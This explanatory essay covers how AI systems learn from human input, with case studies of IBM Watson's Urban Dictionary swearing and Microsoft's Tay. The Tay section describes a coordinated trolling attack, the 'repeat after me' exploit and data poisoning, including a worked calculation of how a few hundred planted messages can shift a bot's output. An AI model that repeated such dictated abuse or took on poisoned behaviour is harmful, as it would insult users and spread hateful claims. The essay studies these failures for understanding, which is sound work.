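# How AI systems learn from people, and why uncurated human input can corrupt them

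## How AI systems learn from people

Most of the AI systems in the news learned what they do from people. Engineers collected records of people doing things such as holding a conversation or recognising a face, instead of writing out rules for these tasks. They then ran a procedure that adjusts a program a little at a time until its output fits the records. This way of building software is called machine learning, and the records are called training data. They can be books and web pages, games between expert players, scores that people gave to a program's answers, or messages from the program's own users.

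People also lie, insult one another and repeat false claims, and a program that learns from them may do the same. The standard example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that went from small talk to racist abuse on Twitter in March 2016. It posted over 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). Days after Tay failed, Brett King, a futurist and co-founder of the mobile-banking startup Moven, published an essay titled "Why we don't want AIs to learn from humans".

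Taken literally, that title faults learning from humans in general, not just from strangers on Twitter. A narrower claim, that unselected human input spoils a system's behaviour, has been popular ever since. If the broad claim is right, careful selection won't help much and engineers should look for ways to do without human data, but if only the narrow claim is right, most of their job is to select that data well.

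In *Learning from Tay*, Loukides (2016) made an early version of this argument the day after Tay's launch. He held that the training data matter more than the algorithm, and that "our artificial intelligentsia" will reflect our prejudices whether or not we display them openly. His other example was Google Photos, which had labelled a black couple as "gorillas" the previous June. He said he was guessing that few of the training pictures showed black people. He concluded that AI could do better "only if we ourselves are better." The argument depends on the premise that training copies whatever is in the data into the program, which is roughly true of one stage of training but much less true of the finished product.

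### Weights, and how training changes them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on hand-written rules. It is built from small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, as lecture slides from Wellesley College describe. The slides caption the unit "This is not in your brain", a reminder not to take the word "neural" literally. Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Deep learning means training networks that have many layers.

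One unit can do almost nothing, so a model's power comes from having many. Leek (2016), in *How to create an AI startup*, described hundreds of thousands or millions of adjustable values, enough to capture "very subtle structure" in records of human behaviour. DeepSeek-V3, a language model used for some examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), has about 600 billion of them.

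Nobody could set 600 billion numbers by hand, so training sets them by repeated correction. The program produces an output for some example, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right answer. For each weight, the training procedure then works out whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would have made the loss smaller, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. Course slides from the University of Washington write the step as

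$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

where *w* is a weight, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the fraction is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and η is the size of the step. The name for this is gradient descent. Finding the slope for every weight in a network with several layers takes a further trick, backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and passes adjustments backwards through the layers. Taylor, in *T for Transformer*, credits Geoffrey Hinton with showing in the 1980s that networks could learn complex patterns this way, at a time when they typically had three or four layers.

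The loop runs until the steps become too small to matter. Within it, only the loss defines better or worse, so what the model learns depends heavily on what the "right answer" is.

### The next-word loss

A language model takes a stretch of text, its context, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The right answer is whatever word the human author wrote next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a toy model with a four-word vocabulary assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the author wrote "all", the model's loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of 0.44, or about 0.82. If the author wrote "that", the loss is about 2.53. The loss would be 0 if the model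 had given the author's word a probability of 1.

Averaged over a text of *T* words, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

that is, the average of minus log *p*(word given what precedes it). Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, consists of making this number small over an enormous pile of text. No teacher has to mark anything, because the text is its own answer key. It also follows that anyone whose writing lands in the pile has, without meaning to, written part of the answer key.

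Making this loss small reproduces frequencies. Suppose one context turns up many times in the data, and in a fraction *f* of the cases the text continues in a particular way. If the model gives that continuation probability *q*, its average loss on the choice is

$$-f\log q-(1-f)\log(1-q)$$

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives *q = f*, so the best prediction is the observed share. In the simplest case, this means counting. Lascarides, in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, estimates the chance of drawing a red M&M by dividing the number of red sweets in 48 packets, 372, by the total, 2,620, which gives 0.142. Statisticians call this method maximum-likelihood estimation.

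Real networks don't keep a table of counts, so Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and what happens to the loss if those probabilities are multiplied by a common factor and everything is then rescaled to total one. If the model gives this group of texts more probability than its share of the data, a factor slightly below one lowers the loss. If it gives the group less, a factor slightly above one does. Training can therefore still reduce the loss unless the model's total for the group matches the data's. This is weaker than a proof that every frequency comes out right, since it concerns only one threshold, and it assumes a network flexible enough to make the adjustment. Still, OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the argument well. Before the later stages of training,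 the model's stated probabilities were close to how often it was right.

Pretraining includes no notion of what ought to be said. Jurafsky and Martin observe that it has no means of enforcing truth. It has no means of enforcing courtesy either. One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may learn to link professors with male pronouns, through the same process by which it learns to link the square root of 4 with 2.

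### A worked example

Suppose a bot's training data contain 1,000 replies to a certain prompt, 30 of them abusive. By the argument above, the loss is smallest when the bot gives abuse a probability of 3%. The average loss on the choice between abusive and other replies is then about 0.135. It would be 0.148 if the bot gave abuse a probability of 1%, and 0.171 at 10%. At a probability of zero the loss would be infinite, because minus the logarithm of zero is infinite. So training that starts from a perfectly polite bot would raise its probability of abuse towards 3%.

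Now a group of users adds 500 abusive replies. The data then contain 530 abusive replies out of 1,500, and the best probability rises from 3% to 35%, even though the program hasn't changed and all 970 decent replies are still there.

The relevant figure is the abusive share of replies to *this* prompt. If the original data had held a million replies to it, with 30,000 abusive, the same 500 additions would have moved the share from 3% to about 3.05%. A very large training set still offers only partial protection, because a million replies spread over thousands of prompts leave most prompts with few replies each. A group that picks one of those prompts needs no more than a few hundred messages to dominate the replies to it.

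The example describes a machine that only counts, but a neural network also generalises. Slides from Northwestern University show the benefit. A model trained on "the cat gets fed" but never on "the dog gets fed" can still predict "fed" after "dog", because it represents cats and dogs in similar ways. A table of word sequences can't, because it has no entry for the dog sentence. For the abused bot, generalising could help or harm. Abuse might spread from the targeted prompt to similar ones, or decent replies to similar prompts might lower the 35%. Arithmetic can't determine which would happen, and this is a large part of why the question needs experiments.

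Generalising also produces errors that were not in the text people wrote. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on flawless data can still be expected to state some falsehoods, because it has to assign probabilities to facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Bad data makes this worse, and they list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause, but a bad output does not by itself prove that the input was bad.

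Developers commonly sharpen the probabilities before the program draws a reply from them. They do this by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes common choices more common and rare ones rarer. Jurafsky and Martin's toy model shows the effect on single words. If we apply the same formula to our bot, treating a whole reply as one draw, sharpening hides a small contamination much better than a large one. A temperature of 0.5 reduces a 3% chance of an abusive reply to about 0.1%, but a 35% chance only to 23%. A bot that always gave its most likely kind of reply would never be abusive in either case, but it would always be abusive once the group had added more than 940 messages.

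Filters can remove abusive replies before training or block them before they reach users. Developers of modern chatbots also train the model further after pretraining, deliberately moving it away from the frequencies in its data. Kalai and colleagues credit these later stages with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which a pretrained model can pick up from the web. But the same GPT-4 measurements show that after reinforcement learning, which trains a system towards whatever earns it a higher score, the model's probabilities no longer matched how often it was right. The jump from 3% to 35% therefore fairly represents a pretrained model without safeguards but is a poor guide to a finished product.

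### Four channels

Human input reaches AI systems as text, demonstrations, ratings and live conversation.

Text is by far the largest channel through which AI systems learn from people. The pretraining collections that Jurafsky and Martin describe include C4, with 156 billion tokens of English web pages, and Dolma, with three trillion tokens of web text, academic papers, code, books, encyclopedias and social media. Hardly any of the people who wrote this material meant it for a machine to read. Authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of it.

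Demonstrations are records of people doing the task itself. In 2016, Leek described a business recipe for using them. A company gets a large number of people to do something repetitive but complicated, such as playing thousands of games of Go or answering customers' requests, records everything, fits a model to the record, and removes the people from the process. The people can be a product's users or paid contractors. Leek noted that the service GoButler used its employees to train a model and then replaced them with it. For language models, the demonstrations are instructions paired with good responses. Developers use them for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, with the same next-word loss, on a smaller set of examples that somebody chose. In a game such as Go, a program can also make its own examples by playing against itself. This is called self-play, and it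 needs no input from people.

When people train a system with ratings, they judge outputs they did not write. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the rater chooses between a refusal and a suggestion to create fake expense reports. The rater picks the refusal, and training makes replies like it more likely and replies like the other less likely. Often a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and replaces them during reinforcement learning. Ratings can teach a system to avoid something, which imitation alone does badly. But they also make people's approval the target, and people sometimes approve of flattery, so a likely fault is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

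AI systems can also learn from live conversation, the channel that Tay made notorious. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student's post from Harvard, treats this as crowdsourcing: if a company uses people's replies to refine a chatbot, strangers supply for free the training data that it would otherwise have to gather and curate. Live conversation in a sense combines the other three channels, since a chat message can serve as text to imitate or as a demonstration, and a thumbs-up is a rating. Developers can inspect a web scrape or a set of paid demonstrations before training on it. With online learning, where a system updates from new interactions while it is in use, whoever uses the system that day chooses the data, possibly without anyone checking it.

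### Where the input ends up

"The bot learned it from its users" can mean three different things, depending on where the users' words went.

An AI system may keep the sentences people give it in a store, a file or database that it searches when it needs a reply. A bad sentence stays in the store until someone deletes it. Finding all the bad sentences may be tedious, but each one can be deleted completely without changing the others.

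Human input may enter only the model's context. A language model bases its output on everything in the conversation so far, so if a user fills that conversation with insults, more insults become a likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin use the term in-context learning for cases where examples in a prompt improve a model's answers, and they stress that prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The effect ends with the conversation, and the next user gets the model as it was. A partial exception is the system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation (the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long). An error there reaches every user, but the developer can fix it by editing the text.

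Bad input may instead have changed the model's weights. The fault then persists across conversations and appears for every user. Developers can't fix it by deleting an entry, because training spreads the influence of each example across the network. The model can also retain the wording of examples nearly intact. Jurafsky and Martin cite work in which attackers got models to reproduce people's names, phone numbers and addresses from the training data. Developers can go back to a copy of the weights saved before the bad input, but this also discards anything good the model has learned since. They can remove the bad material and train again, which costs as much as the original training. Or they can train the model further until the behaviour becomes rare, which is cheaper but leaves it uncertain whether the behaviour is gone.

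Information can move between these places, mostly because companies keep logs. A conversation that was at first only context can be stored overnight and then used to update the weights in the next training run. So a statement that a chatbot "doesn't learn from users" should specify the period it covers.

Commentators have described Tay in all three ways. According to University of Colorado Boulder (2019), the bot added each sentence to its vocabulary for later use, which describes a store. IFLScience blames a feature that made Tay repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and repeating a phrase need not have changed anything beyond that one exchange. Loukides wrote that Tay was learning "in real time" from its conversations, which suggests that its weights were changing, though he was inferring this from outside. None of these accounts comes from Microsoft. They imply quite different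 repairs, and Tay would be a case of human input corrupting a network, as in the 35% example, only if Loukides's account is right.

### What "uncurated" means

Uncurated input is human text, examples or ratings that a system learns from without any person or filter selecting what is fit to learn from. The term refers to the lack of selection, not to the quality of the input. Uncurated input can be harmless, as a thousand unread messages from courteous people might be, and curated input can be harmful if a careful editor chose it for bad purposes.

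Curation is also a matter of degree. Very little of the data that modern language models learn from is fully uncurated. The makers of the C4 dataset, for example, started with a raw crawl of the web, then removed duplicates, code and sentences containing words from a blocklist of offensive terms. Jurafsky and Martin report that developers routinely filter web text for quality and safety before pretraining. Lessons from a case involving raw Twitter messages therefore apply only in part to a model trained on filtered web pages.

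Some bad input is malicious, like the 500 abusive replies in the example. This kind of attack, in which someone deliberately places material in training data to change what a system learns, is called data poisoning. But much of what a system should not learn comes from people who mean no harm. They write sentences in which every professor is a man, assemble photo collections with few black faces, or make jokes that read as facts. The loss does not depend on intent, so 500 abusive replies from pranksters change the frequencies exactly as much as 500 from friends who talk to each other that way.

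Deliberate attacks are much easier to defend against than ordinary unsuitable input. Attackers are often few, act together and repeat themselves, so a company can look for them, limit how much any account contributes, or shut them out. Ordinary unsuitable input has no culprit to block, because it comes from everywhere and most of it was fine in its original setting. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) collected press coverage of Tay. Most of the stories stated or implied that Microsoft should have seen the trouble coming, yet a surprising amount of the commentary cast Tay as an innocent that Twitter had led astray. Blaming trolls makes sense after an attack, but it doesn't help when ordinary input causes the trouble. For example, Fortune's *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of OMG* (2013) reports that Eric Brown, an IBM research scientist, tried to teach the company's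 quiz-winning computer the Urban Dictionary, a popular website of slang definitions written by people who were not attacking IBM.

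## IBM Watson and the Urban Dictionary

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show in which three contestants race to respond to clues and lose money when they are wrong. Watson beat two human champions on January 14, 2011, in a match that aired a month later, according to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project. Watson had about three seconds to answer each clue. In that time it also had to estimate how likely its answer was to be right, because players lose nothing by staying silent.

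Watson's swearing and its repair both depended on how it produced answers. It ran a system called DeepQA, which searched a collection of documents for possible answers and then chose among them with a fairly simple trained formula. A language model, by contrast, composes its answers word by word.

### One clue through DeepQA

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) gives the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon. It spells out the scoring for this clue and describes the other steps for Watson in general.

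Watson began with question analysis. It parsed the clue and looked for the focus, the part that turns the clue into a statement when the answer replaces it. Here the focus is "He". Watson also looked for a word that gives the answer's type. "He" indicates little more than that the answer is male, while "this maneuver" in a chess clue narrows the possibilities a lot. People wrote much of this stage by hand. Ferrucci's (2010) slides, also called *Building Watson*, mention 6,000 rules for processing questions. *Question analysis*, by Lally, Prager and colleagues, describes a mixture of such rules and trained classifiers.

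Several search engines then looked through the documents for text that resembled the clue. The team tuned the search for breadth, until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. If the search found an encyclopedia entry, the entry's title became a candidate answer. If it found a passage from a news story, Watson could use names from the passage as candidates. This produced several hundred candidates per clue. A quick check, such as whether a candidate was the right type of thing, cut them to roughly 100.

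Watson searched again for each remaining candidate answer, adding it to the query. One passage it found for "Nixon" was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring components then rated the evidence. One counted the words the clue and passage shared, giving more credit for rare words. Another measured the longest similar sequences, such as the date. Neither could separate Nixon from Ford, since both names are in the same sentence. A third compared the grammar of the clue and passage. The correct answer is the person who received the pardon, which in the passage is Nixon, so "Ford" got a lower score.

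The last stage was merging and ranking. Watson first combined candidates that meant the same thing, such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy", and pooled their evidence. It then turned each candidate's scores into a confidence, using a formula that Gondek, Lally and colleagues set out in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (2012):

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_0-\sum_m \beta_m x_m}}$$

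Each *x* is a score, each β is the weight on that score, and β₀ is a constant. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method whose result always lies between 0 and 1.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Watson used only three scores, weighted 1 for shared words, 1 for similar sequences and 4 for grammar, plus a constant of −4. Nixon and Ford both score 0.8 for shared words and 0.7 for similar sequences, but Nixon scores 0.9 for grammar and Ford scores 0.2. The weighted sum, including the constant, is 1.1 for Nixon, which gives a confidence of 75%, and −1.7 for Ford, which gives 15%. Watson would buzz in with "Nixon" if 75% exceeded its game strategy's threshold.

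### What Watson learned, and from what

Watson used human writing in two ways. It drew candidate answers and evidence from documents, and it learned from past quiz questions how much weight its ranking formula should give each kind of evidence.

The core of the document collection was a copy of Wikipedia from August 2010, with 3.5 million articles and 13 GB of text. Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, in *Textual resource acquisition and engineering* (2012), chose it after finding that all but 4.53% of the answers to a random 3,500 questions were titles of Wikipedia articles. With other encyclopedias, dictionaries, news stories, the Bible, Shakespeare and text from the web, the collection grew to 59 GB, and accuracy rose from 59% to about 70%. (Wikipedia's *Watson (computer)* gives a much larger figure, four terabytes, but that is disk storage for structured data as well as text.)

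The team was choosy about these additions. Chu-Carroll and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a question-answering system got worse once its web crawl passed about 500 GB. They therefore tested new sources by running the same questions with and without them, and kept a source only if it produced more correct candidates than it displaced. For web text they used a statistical model that picked out paragraphs relevant to an existing article. Some bad ones still got through. The extra material on the novelist Aldous Huxley, born in 1894, included a paragraph calling him the brother of the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, born in 1825. (He was the grandson.)

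Watson learned to rank candidate answers from about 25,000 past *Jeopardy!* questions with known answers. Its search turned these into 5.7 million question-candidate pairs, each with 550 scores and a label marking the candidate as correct or incorrect. Incorrect candidates outnumbered correct ones by about 94 to 1 in the main phases. Training found the weights that best separated correct candidates from incorrect ones.

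A word's frequency in the documents did not alone determine how often Watson gave it as an answer. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which country shares Chile's longest land border. Simple search scores favoured Bolivia, because news stories had often covered a border dispute between Bolivia and Chile. Watson still ranked Argentina first because of its scores for geography, matching passages and reliable sources. A language model that has only been pretrained has no separate scoring step like this to outweigh how often something appears in text.

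### Not a deep learning system

Watson was not a deep learning system, though people often describe it as one, perhaps partly because of the name DeepQA. In the IBM papers, "deep" refers to detailed analysis of language, such as fully parsing a sentence, as opposed to "shallow" methods such as counting shared words. Some of that analysis ran in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, according to *Natural Language Processing With Prolog in the IBM Watson System* (2011).

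The team tried neural networks for the ranking, including networks with several layers. Murdock and Tesauro report in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that logistic regression consistently did better. A logistic regression model amounts to a single unit of a neural network, so one with 550 inputs has 551 adjustable numbers. Watson used separate models for different phases and types of question, but together they still had far fewer adjustable numbers than a model such as DeepSeek-V3, which has hundreds of billions of weights.

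Watson chained its models together in a seven-phase ranking, where later phases could use the confidence scores from earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes multiple stages of logistic regression. Although this looks a little like a network with seven layers, the team finished training each phase against the answer key before starting the next. In deep learning, backpropagation adjusts all the layers together, so the early ones can develop whatever intermediate features help the final output. Engineers designed the scores that Watson took as inputs, and could say what each one measured.

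### The slang dictionary

Brown wanted Watson to manage small talk. According to Fortune, getting Watson to handle subtlety, particularly slang, was harder than adding to its knowledge. The attempt took place about two years before Fortune's January 2013 article, so around the time of the match. The Urban Dictionary looked useful because it explains abbreviations such as OMG and phrases such as "hot mess". But it is also full of profanity, which Watson could not tell apart from polite language. In tests, Watson used the word "bullshit" when answering a researcher's query. Brown's 35-person team developed a filter to stop the swearing and removed the Urban Dictionary from the system.

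It isn't clear that the swear word came from the Urban Dictionary. Fortune also blames Wikipedia for some of Watson's bad habits, and mentions the swear word right after that without naming its source.

DeepQA's design shows how a dictionary could lead to a rude answer. When a question matched a definition, the word it defined became a candidate answer. The IBM team rewrote dictionary definitions as full sentences, such as "A program is a set of structured activities", so that the scoring components could match them better. If the team treated the Urban Dictionary the same way, a question about a word for nonsense could closely match the entry for "bullshit". The word's high scores would be justified, since it is a correct answer.

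Nothing in the published design would have stopped Watson from giving a rude answer. Ferrucci and colleagues list scores for location, dates, popularity, source reliability and much else, but none for politeness. The training labels recorded only whether an answer was right. Even a system with a politeness score would have had few examples to learn from, since a television quiz presumably contains very few rude answers. This explanation is an inference from the design, because nobody seems to have published the query or traced where the word came from.

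The evidence for the episode is thin in other ways too. It is one journalist's account of a laboratory test, apparently with no published measurement behind it. Fortune does not report how many questions the researchers asked, how often Watson swore, or whether it swore less without the dictionary. Later versions of the story do not confirm it. Mole, in *Watson's Potty Mouth*, relies on Fortune but adds that the team loaded the entire Urban Dictionary, and implies that they deleted it because the filter had failed. Fortune's article contains neither detail.

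If the account is accurate, Watson could retrieve words but could not judge when they were appropriate. This weakness is different from corruption through conversation, because the researchers chose the source themselves and Fortune describes no user whose messages changed the system. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's comparison with Tay therefore holds only in part.

The dictionary was useful data because it records how people use slang, and a program meant to understand an angry customer needs to know what the customer's words mean. Brown's team selected the source but, as far as Fortune reports, did not select individual entries. Many entries were suitable for understanding people but not for answering them, and Watson had no way to mark the difference.

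### Why the team could delete the source

Deleting the dictionary could fix the problem because it was stored among Watson's documents, not in its weights. Watson could only choose answers from candidates it found in its sources. Ferrucci and colleagues point out that if the search stage misses the correct answer, the system cannot give it. Likewise, Watson could not answer with a swear word that the search stage did not find. The ranking weights applied to general measures, such as the number of shared words, so there was no weight for "bullshit" to find and undo.

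The team was also used to adding and removing sources, since that was how it tested them. Deleting the Urban Dictionary alone might not have removed all of its influence. Watson used tables and databases that programs had extracted from text, including lists of equivalent names taken from Wikipedia, and the team would have had to delete any built from the Urban Dictionary too. The ranking weights might also have shifted slightly if the team had trained them with the dictionary in place. But retraining was routine, since the team had to retrain its models whenever an experiment changed a component, and Gondek and colleagues count more than 7,000 experiments with the ranking framework.

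Deleting the Urban Dictionary from Watson's memory fixed the problem but also removed harmless slang such as OMG, which Brown had wanted Watson to learn for small talk. The loss mattered little for his new work, training Watson as a diagnostic tool for hospitals.

Removing the Urban Dictionary also couldn't guarantee clean language, because Wikipedia stayed and so, presumably, did Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary that also has entries for swear words. A filter on the output can catch a listed word whatever document it came from, and can leave the slang in the store for interpreting questions. But a filter that works from a word list can't take context into account any more than Watson could, and would block "bullshit" even for a user who had asked which English swear word means nonsense.

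## What happened to Tay

Tay's abusive posts are much better preserved than Watson's swearing, because Tay posted on Twitter, where users took screenshots, while Watson swore in a laboratory in front of IBM staff. But Microsoft never published Tay's code or logs, and people who agree on what Tay posted still disagree about why Tay posted it.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on the morning of March 23, 2016, as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes a bot that wrote in slang and emojis, told jokes, shared horoscopes and commented on selfies. People could also talk to it on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe.

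Users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, soon found Tay. They enjoy provoking people, and a chatbot that answered everyone was an easy target. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The board's first thread about Tay opened at 11:00 (probably Pacific time, since Know Your Meme gives about 2 pm Eastern). For almost six hours, users baited Tay more or less at random. At about 16:50, somebody noticed that Tay would post whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan.

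Before the day was over, Tay had praised Hitler and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom online mobs were already harassing. The Future of Life Institute also lists tweets that endorsed genocide against Mexicans and concentration camps for black people. Some of the output was merely silly, such as a claim that the Moon landings were a hoax.

Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. In that time it posted 96,000 tweets, an average of 100 a minute, which was far too many for any staff to have read before they went out. Neff and Nagy found only about 93,000 on the account at the end of April, perhaps because Microsoft had deleted some of the worst.

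On March 30, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft shut it down again and made the account private.

### What Microsoft disclosed

Before the trouble started, Microsoft published a short description of how it built Tay, which OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quotes at length. The main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote more material. Fortune (2016) noted on launch day that Microsoft did not name the AI techniques it used, and Microsoft declined to tell NPR (2016) how it had written Tay's algorithm.

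Microsoft also promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted by Snopes (2016). The same sentence goes on to say that the experience would become more personalised, though readers naturally took it to mean that Tay was learning from Twitter. One of Tay's developers likewise told BuzzFeed that it got smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you", according to Walker (2016). CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reports that Tay could keep a profile of each user, with a nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. Remembering such details makes a bot better at talking to one user without changing how it talks to others.

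"Learning" could also have meant something Microsoft's engineers would do later. The company kept anonymised conversations for up to a year, and a spokeswoman said that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products". These facts don't rule out that Tay learned on the spot, but they mean the advertising can't settle whether it did.

After the abuse began, Microsoft gave three different explanations within days. In its first statement, quoted by Snopes, the company said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". On March 24, it instead blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports. On March 25, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

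Lee wrote that his team had built in "a lot of filtering", studied how varied groups of users interacted with Tay, and stress-tested it. They had prepared for many kinds of abuse but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", in which a group of people "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack but did not say what the vulnerability was.

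Lee's apology referred to a specific vulnerability that engineers were "hard at work addressing", which sounds more like a faulty feature than a problem with learning in general. But he also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", and that his team had expected the AI to improve through more interaction. Supporters of either main explanation for what went wrong can therefore quote the apology.

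### The case for poisoning

The better-known explanation is that Tay trained on its conversations and trolls spoiled the training data. Even a simple attack could do this. In the earlier example, 500 messages raised the chance of abuse from 3% to 35%, and the bot would then start to insult users who had not provoked it. The Future of Life Institute describes the same sequence in Tay, which at first only repeated what trolls told it but soon made offensive remarks without being goaded.

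A programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that something similar had happened to his own chatbot, which turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. He said he used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic user, and that months later the bot was much better but still made occasional racist remarks. Thomas quotes the story to show that persistent trolling can poison a bot, although he doubts that trolling explains the worst of what Tay said.

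Security professionals largely treat Tay as a case of poisoning. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and calls its entry on the case "Tay Poisoning". PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a third-party copy, describes a coordinated attack that directed abusive language at Tay, "which eventually led to Tay generating similarly inflammatory content". An entry in the catalogue's predecessor, preserved in Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, explains more precisely that Tay used its interactions as training data and that ordinary Twitter users coordinated to exploit this feedback loop.

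That is a firm statement about the inside of a program nobody outside Microsoft had seen. The older entry cites two sources, Lee's apology and an article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and the apology doesn't mention training data. The MITRE classification may well be right, and it is the most official-looking description of the case. But it adds little to the evidence because it is based on published accounts, not a separate investigation.

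### The case for dictation

Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger, thought almost everybody had misread the story. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he describes the trick. A user wrote "repeat after me" and Tay agreed to try. The user then sent something vile, Tay posted it word for word, and the user took a screenshot of only the last step. Ottenheimer writes that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". The Verge also searched the tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written.

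If he is right, Tay repeated what people wrote without learning from it, so it was not corrupted. Microsoft had left on a feature that let any stranger publish under Tay's name, and in that case removing the feature would have fixed the problem.

Thomas at first tried to combine the two explanations by suggesting that dictated phrases went into Tay's stock of language, where Tay could reuse and remix them in later conversations. He then looked for reused dictated text, found none, and withdrew the suggestion in an update to the same post. He also argued that if Tay had been learning quickly from what people sent it, the damage should have started earlier and built up gradually. On his reading, almost six hours of trolling did not poison Tay, and the serious trouble began only after somebody discovered the command.

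This is decent evidence, but it comes from two bloggers working quickly. Ottenheimer does not say how many tweets were dictated and how many were not, or explain how he classified them. He describes the examples he posted as a small, non-random sample. Thomas's failure to find reused phrases would be stronger evidence if he had searched systematically. He also warned readers that he was extrapolating without access to the code.

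Thomas had weaker evidence about which software Tay used. ALICE is a free chatbot whose hand-written rules each pair a pattern in the user's message with a template for the reply. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas reported that a public set of ALICE rules included one for "repeat after me" and one for "repeat this". He inferred that Tay used ALICE or a similar library, and that Microsoft had forgotten to remove the rule.

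But when Thomas typed "repeat after me" into the public version of ALICE, it replied with three dots. In the rule set he had found, the same words triggered a request to have a proper conversation and not play word games. Only "repeat this" made ALICE repeat anything, so the phrase that worked on Tay didn't work on ALICE. Microsoft could have changed the rule, but its engineers could just as easily have written their own. Ottenheimer nevertheless cited Thomas's posts as "scientific proof" that the AI had not been compromised.

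Tay almost certainly had some hand-written rules. Ars Technica reported that Tay gave safe, canned answers on certain sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. Thomas found a fixed reply on Gamergate, the harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn. The "please take a rest" message that Tay repeated on March 30 looks like another fixed reply. A repeating rule would fit with these, but Ars Technica left open whether engineers had built in the repeating behaviour or Tay had picked it up in some other way.

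### Replies that nobody dictated

Users did not dictate everything Tay wrote. New America recounts that when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up", followed by a clapping-hands emoji. Another user, after a long and fairly banal conversation, asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas recovered this exchange from Google's cache of the thread and agreed that nobody had dictated the answer.

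The number of such replies is hard to know. The press relied heavily on screenshots from the trolls, and as Thomas pointed out, a screenshot can leave out the command that came just before. Some conversations took place in private messages, where outsiders couldn't check the thread.

Even when users didn't dictate Tay's replies, Tay didn't necessarily learn those replies from them. In *TayAndYou*, a post on Smerity.com, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity offers a third explanation, that Tay was "toxic before human contact". He shows a witty reply by Tay that duplicates somebody's tweet from a month earlier. He writes that many of the replies that got the most attention, clever or offensive, were near-copies of older text. If so, they came from the public data Microsoft had collected before launch, and Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all.

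The volume of tweets makes this more plausible. Suppose that Microsoft's cleaning had worked well and only one reply in 2,000 was offensive. Tay's 96,000 tweets would still have included 48 offensive ones, more than enough for a day of headlines. The true number would probably be higher, because trolls kept steering Tay towards the subjects on which people write the worst things. Merity likewise argues that with so many tweets and so little oversight, somebody was almost bound to find any insulting reply that Tay could give.

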